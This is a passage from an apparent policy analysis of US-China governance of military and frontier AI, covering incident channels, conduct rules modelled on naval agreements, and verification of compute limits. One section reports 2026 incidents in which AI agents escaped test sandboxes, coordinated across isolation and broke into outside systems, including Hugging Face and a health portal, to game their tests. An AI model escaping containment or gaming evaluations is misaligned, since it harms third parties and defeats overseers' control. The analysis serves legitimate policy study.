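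His claim is most plausible for nuclear weapons. Suppose a rule that humans must decide on nuclear use improves each side's safety by 5, and neither side gives up anything because both already intended to follow it. In Snidal's formula, where r is the weight on relative gains, each side values the rule at 5 − 5r, so both would accept it at any r below 1.

Conventional operations are different because human approval takes time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster and gain an advantage over their opponents. Suppose a strict rule still gives each side a safety benefit of 5, but the loss of speed offsets 4 of that for the side that relies more on automation and 1 for the other, leaving net gains of 1 and 4. The side that relies more on automation values the rule at 1 − 4r,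 so it refuses if r is above 0.25.

If the two sides loosen the rule so that a commander has to approve an operation only at the start, neither loses any speed, but each gains only 1 in safety. With r at 0.5, the side that relies more on automation values the strict rule at −1 and the loose one at 0.5. The two governments could agree on the loose rule and truthfully say that it does not affect their competition, but it would do little to prevent the accidents that worry them.

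Bessent's claim therefore cannot be judged until the governments decide what they mean by human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the rule would work or be monitored. Liao wants them to specify which decisions humans must make, because commanders under wartime pressure could otherwise come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would still be involved, but might only approve what the machine had chosen.

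The two governments were also competing openly at the time of the talks. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent's own department helped draft the restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. This competition does not make the understanding false, since the superpowers signed the accident measures of 1971 while both were building missiles. But the chip dispute gives Chinese officials reason to wonder whether the next American safety proposal is meant to hold China back.

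### No agreement to slow down

Neither government has offered to slow AI development. In September, as prominent people in the AI industry called for a slower pace, Trump dismissed fears of catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" that would help China win. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called similar warnings from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Each side suspected that restraint would benefit the other, which is a direct example of the concern about relative gains.

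Both leaders softened their language after the September summit, but their positions on AI development changed little. In Shenzhen Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but said they had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi talks more about safety and human control, but one goal in China's latest five-year plan is to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

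The War on the Rocks article argues that the channel can succeed despite all this because it requires so little. It would not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power, so the article judges it as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control. The article also warns that governments can easily abandon such measures, and that diplomats may become so absorbed in talks that they forget what the talks were meant to prevent. Russia abandoned one such measure in 2023, when it said it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

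Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel reported by VOA that September's limited results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Chan, by contrast, thinks Trump has more freedom to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead, though Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

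The Cold War record suggests that both may be right, but about different agreements. Washington and Moscow opened the hotline in 1963, when the United States was well ahead in long-range nuclear weapons, but began negotiating missile limits only after the Soviet Union had caught up. A government that is ahead gives up little by sharing a telephone line, but it has much less reason to accept equal ceilings. A government that is behind has little reason to accept a freeze.

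Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival depends on how well both sides protect sensitive information. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved American companies, so if both governments had the same duty to notify each other, Washington might at first have to reveal more than Beijing. They could reduce this problem by limiting the first notice to what the other side needs to protect itself, such as which systems are affected, whether the activity has stopped and whom to contact. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

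## Rules of conduct for AI incidents

The incident channel would help the United States and China explain an AI incident after it had begun. With rules of conduct, the two governments would also agree in advance on what their AI systems must not do and how to respond if a system did it anyway. Several scholars have proposed such rules, often modeled on the 1972 naval agreement.

### An Incidents at Sea agreement for machines

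Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation. They worried about drones and uncrewed ships meeting a rival's forces in disputed places such as the South China Sea. A human captain can follow an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can depart from an order that no longer makes sense. A machine follows its programming. Its commanders cannot foresee every situation it will meet, so by sending it into a crisis they commit themselves in advance to actions they may regret.

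Under the proposed agreement, governments would set rules for how their machines behave near each other's forces, mainly at sea and in the air. They could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and let their militaries consult about problems, perhaps over a hotline. Horowitz and Scharre thought the agreement need not be legally binding, but that governments would probably have to write it down so everyone knew what to expect.

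They also drew on prize law, the old European rules for how warships and privateers treated other ships in wartime. Privateers were private vessels that governments licensed to attack enemy trade. No government could supervise a captain weeks from port, so prize law set out which ships he could attack and how he had to treat their crews. A drone out of contact with its base poses a similar problem. Privateers may be an even better precedent for AI companies, because governments had to answer for ships they did not own.

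Ideally, breaking the rules would hurt the state that broke them. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a country announcing that its uncrewed ships will fire only if fired on first. If every country did the same, no uncrewed ship would start a fight. But they also describe how prize law failed in the First World War. Submarines had to surface to follow it, which left them open to attack, so navies stopped following it. Governments are unlikely to keep a rule in wartime if it makes a valuable weapon useless.

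The idea had some early support in China. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese armed forces, recommended confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, citing the Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example. The idea developed slowly after that. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether a similar agreement for AI was feasible, and a workshop with experts from companies, governments and armed forces. One participant thought people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all previous years combined.

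### Which naval features carry over?

The table compares the features that helped the naval agreement with conditions for two kinds of AI system. The entries are rough judgements.

| Feature of the 1972 agreement | Drones and uncrewed ships | Software agents on networks |
|---|---|---|
| Each side could see what the other did | Yes, though not the software behind it | Partly, and often late |
| Each ship had a known operator | Usually, and markings could help | Often not |
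| Officers on both sides shared a profession | Yes, among the officers in charge | Weakly, since companies run most agents |
| Traffic rules already existed | Yes | Nothing as detailed or widely followed |
| Both sides were about equally exposed | Roughly, but less so near China's coast | Unclear |
| Specialists reviewed complaints in private | Existing naval talks could do this | The two sides would have to set this up |

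Most of the features carry over to drones and ships. A navy can film an uncrewed boat cutting across a destroyer's bow, even though it cannot inspect the boat's code. Horowitz and Scharre see this as a benefit of regulating conduct, because hidden code is a major obstacle to verifying arms control for autonomous weapons.

Machines may need more precise rules than captains do. An experienced officer can judge what the 1972 rule means by staying well clear of other ships, but an engineer programming a boat has to choose an exact distance. If American engineers chose 200 metres and Chinese engineers chose 1,000, Chinese officers could think American boats were breaking the rule when they were working as designed. To agree on one distance, the two navies would have to face the same argument about fixed distances that the Americans and Soviets had.

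Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous craft with paint, lights or radio signals. A crew that knew a drone was steering itself might be slower to see a strange manoeuvre as a threat. But a government could use a false marking to blame software for a deliberate close pass. Marking which country a drone belongs to would probably be more useful than marking how autonomous it is, because the other navy would then know where to complain whether the pass was deliberate or a software error.

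The existing rules have at least one gap. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* describes how a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an uncrewed aircraft. These actions would have broken the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the aircraft had carried a crew. The United States and Russia could close this gap with a short amendment.

Governments may care less about the risk of incidents involving drones. The two navies wanted rules in 1972 partly because a collision could kill sailors, whereas a government that loses a drone mostly loses money. Leaders might therefore take more chances with drones, but they might also feel less pressure to retaliate when they lose one.

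Horowitz and Scharre also suggest keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas, possibly including other countries' exclusive economic zones. This would suit China, which objects to American surveillance in its zone, but the United States would probably refuse because the rule would restrict that surveillance. They recognise that the most dangerous areas are often those where governments disagree about territory. Governments would find it easier to agree on general safety rules than on which areas to put off limits.

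American and Chinese officers could add drones to the agenda of the maritime talks they have held since 1998. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use those talks as a model for a standing dialogue on AI, in which the countries would develop shared definitions and routinely exchange information. They think the two governments can sustain such talks if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some value in attending. But China has often suspended the maritime talks in protest, and could do the same with talks on AI.

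### Red lines for software agents

In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, the proposals deal more with networks than with ships.

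Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI must never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He wants the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the same phrase for different degrees of autonomy.

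A rule about who makes a decision is hard to check from outside. Sisson's rule would allow a general to order an AI-enabled attack on a power grid but forbid software from launching the same attack by itself. The engineers defending the grid might not be able to tell the difference. Jiang's protection for healthcare would be easier to check if it meant staying out of hospital networks entirely, because a hospital could report an intrusion without knowing who had ordered it.

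Nuclear command systems need protection most, but governments would find it hard to complain about violations. A government that found a foreign agent in its command network might keep quiet, because complaining would reveal to its rival where the network was weak. A red line could still be useful if it led each government to put stricter controls on its own systems, but neither could expect to enforce it through a procedure like the navies' yearly review.

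Some other Chinese experts support similar measures. Teng, an expert quoted by China Daily (2026), recommends emergency channels and sharing information about threats to hospitals and power grids. Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that helps run the dialogue with Brookings, considers AI-enabled cyber risks a logical place to start. But neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson's and Jiang's proposals. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* is cautious about red lines in general. Triolo had suggested them for cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors, but the article describes this as more than the next phase of talks can deliver.

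The main difficulty is attribution, or working out who is responsible for an intrusion. A warship can be identified by its flag, but an AI agent may run on rented servers in a third country. Engineers may trace the traffic to a data centre without learning which company sent it. Even if they identify the company, they may not know whether its government was involved.

Spying makes the rules harder to write. Both governments gather intelligence from each other's networks, so they would probably reject a ban on all unauthorised entry, or sign it and break it. The 1972 agreement let ships keep watching each other but tried to make it safer. A rule for AI agents could similarly protect hospitals and power stations without restricting ordinary espionage. Both governments would give up less than under a full ban.

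The two countries also lack a group like the naval officers who ran the 1972 agreement. Most of the people who understand these agents work for companies. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, many of China's best technical experts work at private research institutes that cannot make companies share internal logs. A private review would need people with both the technical knowledge and the authority to get answers.

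Lonergan, who wrote the War on the Rocks article on the incident channel, argues that arms control would be difficult for AI because cheating is hard to detect, governments do not want to disclose what their systems can do, nobody knows how much military advantage AI will bring, and the technology changes quickly. Rules of conduct avoid some of these problems. A government can stay out of hospital networks without revealing how good its models are or giving up much military advantage. A rule about hospitals should also stay useful longer than one that defines a particular type of model. But cheating would still be hard to detect, because the victim may not find the intrusion or its source.

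Rules of conduct would also do nothing about mistakes inside one government, because they cover only how each side's systems behave towards the other. They would not stop officials from believing a false report from their own systems. Lonergan mentions a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran.

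### The incidents of 2026

Incidents involving AI agents became frequent in the summer of 2026. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, described them in mid-September in *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He wrote that within ten weeks, multiple agents had reportedly broken out of their test environments and into outside systems to cheat on their tests.

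The attack on Hugging Face in July shows why a report has to include more than the company's name. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents that broke in belonged to a group of about 1,200 that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI's test was supposed to isolate them from one another. If OpenAI had reported and stopped only one agent, Hugging Face could have thought the danger was over while hundreds of others carried on.

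METR also concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. A foreign government could hardly have guessed this from its own logs. It might reasonably have assumed that hundreds of coordinated intruders were working for the United States.

Anthropic took longer to disclose incidents involving its models. On 30 July the company announced that its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public learned of the problem at least three months after the earliest tests. The announcement date does not show when Anthropic first knew or when it told the victims. A foreign government needs to hear about such an incident within hours.

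In another case, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, according to VOA. Of these cases, this one is the most similar to what American and Chinese officials should fear, because an American company's agent entered a foreign government's system. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered an attack. If the agent had broken into a Chinese government system, Chinese officials would probably have been much less willing to assume it was an accident.

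These cases suggest that a first report should identify the company responsible and the systems affected, and state how many agents there were, whether they have all stopped and whether they copied any data. The agents' purpose can wait for a later report, because investigators may need weeks to establish it. But American officials may not hear about an incident at all. Delo notes that no federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, although some states do. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September sets no deadline for reporting.

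### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Rules could save time in a case like this one. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into the network of a hospital in Chengdu at 9 a.m. on a summer day, 6 p.m. the previous day in California. Patient records stop loading. Staff switch to paper and postpone operations, and by noon engineers have traced the traffic to a data centre in the United States.

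In one version, the two governments have neither a channel nor rules. In another, they have a channel staffed at all hours, like the nuclear risk reduction centres. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses these centres as a model.

The third version adds four rules:

- AI agents must stay out of hospital networks.
- Each government keeps a register of companies that test agents online, the internet addresses they use and an engineer who can stop each test at any hour.
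- Duty officers can ask about an intrusion without waiting for permission.
- Once a government learns that an agent from its territory is in a hospital, it must have the agent stopped, whether or not anyone intended the intrusion. If the agent stops, the other government must wait 24 hours before retaliating.

All the times below are invented.

| Hours after entry | No channel or rules | Channel only | Channel and rules |
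|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Engineers trace the traffic to the United States | The same, and staff ask for permission to send a query | The same, and Beijing sends a query immediately |
| 4 | Officials in Beijing debate whether this is an attack | Staff are still waiting | Washington finds the company on the register and phones its engineer |
| 5 | The debate continues | Staff are still waiting | The company stops the agent |
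| 6 | The debate continues | Staff are still waiting | Washington confirms this and names a contact |
| 9 | Beijing publicly accuses the United States | Beijing sends the query | The hospital is restoring its records |
| 17 | Washington denies involvement | American officials identify the company | Engineers on both sides compare what they know |
| 18 | Beijing considers retaliating | The company stops the agent | The comparison continues |
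| 19 | Beijing is still considering retaliation | Washington replies | The comparison continues |
| A week or more | The company discovers that the agent was its own | The two sides may discuss the cause | The company sends a full report |

In the version without a channel, Washington denies involvement and believes its denial is true. When the company discovers its mistake a week later, the denial looks like a lie, and Chinese officials have more reason to doubt the next one. The dispute could also escalate before either government has decided anything. Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side might mistake that response for an attack and retaliate.

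The channel's 19-hour reply time assumes that Chinese staff need only six hours to get permission to send their query. Carla Freeman, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks such approval may take much longer. In remarks quoted by The Straits Times, she says Chinese officials do not want to communicate with the United States until their top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. Advance permission to send standard queries would therefore be one of the most valuable parts of an agreement, and perhaps one of the hardest for Beijing to accept.

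With rules, the reply comes 13 hours sooner. Sending the query without waiting for permission saves six hours, and finding the company in one hour instead of eight saves the other seven. The United States could save those seven hours without Chinese agreement by creating the register itself, and could use it for incidents in other countries too.

The example may overstate how well the rules would work. An agent might reach the hospital from an address that is not on the register, especially if it had escaped its test environment and was using someone else's computers. American officials would then have to search for the company much as they do in the channel-only version. The company's engineer might also stop the original test without stopping every copy of the agent. The rules should still help in simpler cases, and the duty to stop would continue until the hospital confirmed that the activity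 had ended.

### Could a government pass off an attack as an accident?

A government could attack a hospital on purpose, blame a company's AI agent and promise to investigate. It might even use the agreed rules as a guide to what to say. LaRoche raised a similar doubt about an AI hotline in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026.

Even without an agreement, attackers can already claim falsely that an intrusion was an accident. Rules could make this excuse less useful by giving a government the same immediate duties whether or not the intrusion was accidental. The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities did this for lasers and interference with command networks. If a government has to stop the intrusion and help repair the damage either way, it gains less by lying about the cause.

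Its response would also give the other side some evidence. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that an intrusion is deliberate. They expect a government to stop the agent quickly and help the hospital in 90 per cent of real accidents, but in only 30 per cent of deliberate attacks. If the Americans do both, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.125

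or 12.5 per cent. But this works only if an attacker would lose something by stopping. If attackers also helped 90 per cent of the time, as spies who already had the records might, the chance would stay at 30 per cent.

Repeated accidents should make the excuse less believable. Lonergan points out that even voluntary measures can give early warning, because each side notices when the other departs from the behaviour they both expect. If one country's companies caused a hospital accident on average once every ten years, and the accidents were independent, the chance of two or more in a given year would be about 1 in 200. But AI accidents may not be independent. One fault in a widely used model could cause dozens of accidents in a week, so a cluster would be weaker evidence of an attack than this calculation suggests. Investigators would need to know whether the agents shared a model or a test.

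A query can also help an attacker. When Chinese engineers list the addresses and systems involved, they show what they have detected, and an American spy could use this to hide better next time. The engineers could limit the risk by asking only about the activity they need stopped, without revealing their methods. The limited inspections in the INF Treaty were similar, except that here the side asking the question is the one protecting its secrets.

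The objection is strongest in a major crisis. A government about to start a war might need its rival to hesitate for only a few hours, and would care little about its reputation at next year's review. According to *Uncrewed but Confident*, the War on the Rocks article on drones, scenario exercises suggest that confidence-building measures may not work in a full-blown crisis. The 24-hour pause in the hospital example should therefore apply only to retaliation, so the hospital could still disconnect its network and the armed forces could raise their alert level. Even with that limit, either government might drop the pause if several hospitals and a power station failed on the same morning during a dispute over Taiwan.

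## Limits on AI development and military AI

Unlike rules of conduct, SALT and the INF Treaty limited the weapons each side could own. To limit AI in the same way, the United States and China would first have to agree on what to count.

### What would a treaty count?

| What the treaty limits | What inspectors would look for | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers and the chips themselves | They are small and easy to move |
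| Computing power | Large data centres and the total speed of their chips | A government could spread its chips over many sites |
| Training runs | The number of calculations that went into one model | Better methods get more ability from the same number |
| Deployed systems | Copies of a model in use | Anyone with the file can make another copy |
| Permitted uses | The tasks that people give a model | Civilian and military tasks can look the same |

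Chips are harder to count than missile silos because they are easy to move. A few trucks could carry thousands of them to a building that looks like any other warehouse. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites a warning that chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

AI models are even harder to count than missiles. The Soviet Union needed a factory to make another SS-20 missile, but anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can copy them like any other file. Each copy still needs chips to run on, much as a missile needs a launcher, so chips may be the closest equivalent to launchers that an AI treaty could count.

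Counting chips does not show what their owner has done with them. Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes as a standard trigger for extra regulatory scrutiny. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach the cap in

10²⁶ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 25 million seconds

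or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days. Inspectors would therefore need to know how long the chips had worked on one model, which no satellite can photograph.

The cap would also allow more capable models over time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on computing power would not stop progress, because companies would go on improving their data and methods. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability each year, then after three years a company could use a permitted training run to build a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computation. The superpowers had a similar problem after they limited missile launchers in 1972, because their engineers kept adding warheads to the missiles.

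Belfield still thinks that the most advanced training is easier to govern than most software, because it needs huge, expensive sites. He estimated that by 2030 the largest training run might use five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. For many steps in making advanced chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. By comparison, each type of equipment on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield accepts that his case would weaken if more computing power stopped producing better models, if methods improved greatly, or if companies learned to train one model across many scattered sites.

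### Six ways to check computing power

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation working paper that has not had formal peer review, contains the most detailed plan for checking such limits. The plan tracks chips because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little space to track. It covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

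Under the plan, companies and governments would declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large jobs, and that nobody had a hidden cluster. Anyone planning to cheat would look for the weakest check. For example, if inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching each of the first three kinds of violation but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, a cheat would do best to build a hidden cluster.

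Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods.

| Method | What inspectors check | What a rival might learn | What a cheat might hide | What is not ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip used | Models and data, if the security fails | Work on chips with a secret flaw | Chips that can resist tampering by a government |
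| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Models and data, if a tap leaks | Encrypted traffic, or traffic that misses the taps | The best taps, and software to analyse what they record |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the chips did more work than their owner declared | How the owner runs its chips | Small jobs within the margin of error | Accurate models of normal power use |
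| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Secrets that staff reveal by mistake | A project with a small, loyal team | Little, but nobody knows how well it would work |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts agree | The same | Anything that staff can lie about convincingly | Little, but reliability is unclear |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepts can find | Anything the spies find | A well-guarded project | Already in use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

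The first method would give the fullest record, but it depends on chips that one side may have designed and the other side operates. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in the technologies that it and a competitor use to protect data inside chips. If existing chips proved too insecure, owners might have to replace them. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

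Taps and sensors avoid some of this trouble because engineers could add them to existing data centres. Both sides would examine the designs first. Inspectors could also pick random pieces of a declared training run, repeat them on a separate computer, and check whether the results roughly match. If the chips had used more power than the declared work required, their owner might have been running something else.

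If sensors could measure the work of a 100,000-chip site only to within 5 per cent, its owner could hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough to count as a major project under Baker and colleagues' definition. They suggest that governments could start with a higher threshold, such as hundreds of thousands of chips, but smaller projects would then be legal.

Researchers have made some progress on individual parts of the plan. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic of a whole cluster without requiring a processor that both sides trust. The record would help inspectors check declared work and spot extra jobs at known sites, but they would still have to work out whether the jobs broke any rules. The proposal does not cover hidden clusters.

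To find those, Baker and colleagues would trace samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. This would work better for new chips than for chips already sold. Satellites might miss an underground or underwater data centre, but the people who built it might reveal it. So might the people developing AI there. OpenAI publicly credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project could involve fewer people, especially if AI systems took over more of the engineering.

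Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. They call for pilot projects and for independent experts to try to break the equipment. Negotiators who wanted an agreement soon would have to rely mainly on staff and spies.

### What would inspectors see?

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between catching cheats and exposing secrets looks worse for data centres than for missile bases. An American inspector could learn something about a Soviet missile without gaining the missile itself, whereas someone who copied a model's weights from a data centre would have the model.

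The location of a data centre is less sensitive than the model inside it. The superpowers gave each other lists of their missile bases even though the lists could help a rival choose targets, a danger that governments might also fear in listing their data centres. Checking what happens inside a data centre without revealing the model is more difficult.

Baker and colleagues suggest a jointly guarded computer cluster. The inspecting country would supply and run the machines, so it could trust the result. The inspected country would control the room and everything that left it. A large model could go in, and only a small amount of information, perhaps just "pass" or "fail", would come out. This resembles the scanner at Votkinsk, which measured part of a missile without opening the canister. The UK's AI Security Institute has already run a small test of confidential safety checks with Anthropic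 and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools. But Anthropic was cooperating, and a hostile government would try much harder to cheat.

Each additional check makes inspectors more likely to detect cheating but also increases the risk of exposing the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has faked 1 per cent of its training records, inspectors check randomly chosen pieces of them, and each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model.

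| Pieces checked | Chance of finding a fake | Chance of a leak | Chance of a leak if equipment is ten times safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |

Few governments would accept a one in four chance of losing their best model. With safer equipment they might allow all 300 checks. A deal could therefore depend on the engineering, provided that each side believes the safety figures. The taps could also contain hidden parts for spying or sabotage, so Baker and colleagues want simple devices with no internet connection.

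### Why military AI is harder to limit

Most technology has both civilian and military uses, but governments have still limited some of it, including rockets and aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that how this overlap affects arms control depends on whether inspectors can tell military and civilian uses apart, and on how far the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy.

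If the military and civilian uses of a technology look different, governments can limit one and leave the other alone. If they look alike but only a few sites have the technology, inspectors can examine those sites closely. Limits are hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors would have to search much of the economy and would learn many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

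The SS-20 was an easy case by this standard, because it was purely a weapon and stayed with the armed forces. General-purpose AI is close to the hardest case, because a hospital could use a language model to plan operations and an army could use the same model to help choose targets.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give another example from the INF Treaty. Inspectors could distinguish an SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can show whether an AI model will behave dangerously. Researchers are trying to explain how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that other experts would accept as conclusive.

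Hatz describes a proposal, also based on the INF Treaty, to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. Governments could perhaps keep military models in separate data centres. This would help inspectors count military sites, but a government could still cheat by running military work in a commercial data centre.

Many military systems would also be too small to detect under the RAND plan. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that narrow military tasks may not need large-scale AI. A program that recognises tanks could run on a drone's own chip, where power meters in data centres would not register it. Even if inspectors confirmed that a drone could not fire without a person's approval, its owner might remove that restriction with a software update the next day.

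For such weapons, limits on particular uses seem more realistic than limits on numbers. Several works in Hatz's review recommend restricting specific capabilities that both sides would prefer to do without. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI, since governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They see confidence-building measures as a way to begin, and want AI researchers to help develop the missing verification methods.

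### Who is ahead, and by how much?

The United States and the Soviet Union limited long-range missiles only after they had reached rough parity. Before that, according to Fujimoto and Benz, the United States tried to lock in its lead through its nuclear policy.

Hatz's review contains a similar lesson from 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

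Most current estimates put China several months behind in AI.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* | China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier |
| ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* | Six to seven months now, or 13 to 14 if China could not follow American work |
| Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* | Possibly up to nine months, as the United States restricts chips and tries to stop Chinese companies from training on the output of American models |
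| China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) | A performance gap of around 3 per cent, the smallest on record |

The figure from China Daily, a state newspaper, seems much smaller than the others but could be consistent with them. On a test where the best score rises by 6 per cent a year, a country six months behind would score about 3 per cent lower. Each government can therefore choose the measure that suits it, as the superpowers did when one counted launchers and the other warheads.

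The gap in computing power is far larger. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China. If China has 1 unit and the United States has 16, the obvious limits would work out as follows.

| Limit | United States | China | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze both | 16 | 1 | China would have to stay far behind |
| Equal ceiling at China's level | 1 | 1 | The United States would give up 94 per cent of its computing power |
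| Equal ceiling at the American level | 16 | 1, rising to 16 | Washington would be approving a huge Chinese build-up |
| Halve both | 8 | 0.5 | China would make a sacrifice and remain just as far behind |

A cap on each training run might be easier to accept, since both countries could build models of the same size. But the United States could still carry out about 16 times as many runs, or use the spare chips for military work. SALT negotiators traded advantages in different weapons, and the nearest equivalent might be for China to accept limits in exchange for American chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that Washington could allow more exports if it could check how buyers used them, and Belfield proposes making access to chips the main reward for accepting oversight. The new American restrictions of November 2026 instead tighten access to chips.

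American opponents of a slowdown say the U.S. lead is too small to risk. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put it at "only six to nine months" and concluded that every month mattered. This argument is strongest if a small lead could decide the contest, as some officials believe.

ChinaTalk disputes the idea that the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models, so if American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less new material to learn from. Limits on computing power might also set companies back less than they seem to. If each step up in ability required ten times as much computing power, a company that gave up half its computing power would lose only about 0.3 of a step.

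If ChinaTalk is right, Washington could slow down without waiting for a treaty. The argument is less reassuring to Beijing because it implies that China would slow down too and stay behind. It also depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American work, which is hard to measure from outside.

Parity might make agreement easier but still be dangerous. Hatz cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which competition is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. In the same model, spending more on safety can increase the total risk if it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner.

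Hendrycks and colleagues, discussed by Hatz and by Fujimoto and Benz, propose another way to reproduce the nuclear balance. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each country would deter the other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects. If those threats were credible, a small lead would be less decisive, and limits might be easier to accept. But a country can sabotage only what it can find, so hidden data centres would be as much a problem for it as for a treaty inspector. A list of declared sites could also help a country that planned to attack without waiting for a violation.

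### When would the limits end?

Finke asks a question that most proposals leave open: if governments cap the computing power that companies may use for training, how should they decide when it is safe to raise the cap?

Finke imagines a treaty among NATO countries and China, with the United States about seven months ahead. Inspectors would check the size of training runs, and Finke refers readers to other researchers for the verification methods. Such a treaty would therefore expose the same secrets and miss the same hidden clusters as those methods.

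The test for raising the cap is the part that Finke considers unready. Governments could wait for a long period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause one. A quiet period would also provide little evidence about more powerful systems. Governments could instead ask experts to certify that AI had become safe, but might not accept their judgement about which risks mattered most.

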